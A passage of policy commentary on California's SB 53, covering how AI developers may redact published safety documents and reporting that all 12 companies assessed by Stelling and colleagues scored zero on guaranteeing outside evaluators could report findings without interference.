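Some of these details could help an attacker or a competitor. SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The public's best substitute for reading the full version is then an outside evaluator who can read it. But all 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for promising that evaluators could report their findings without interference or suppression.
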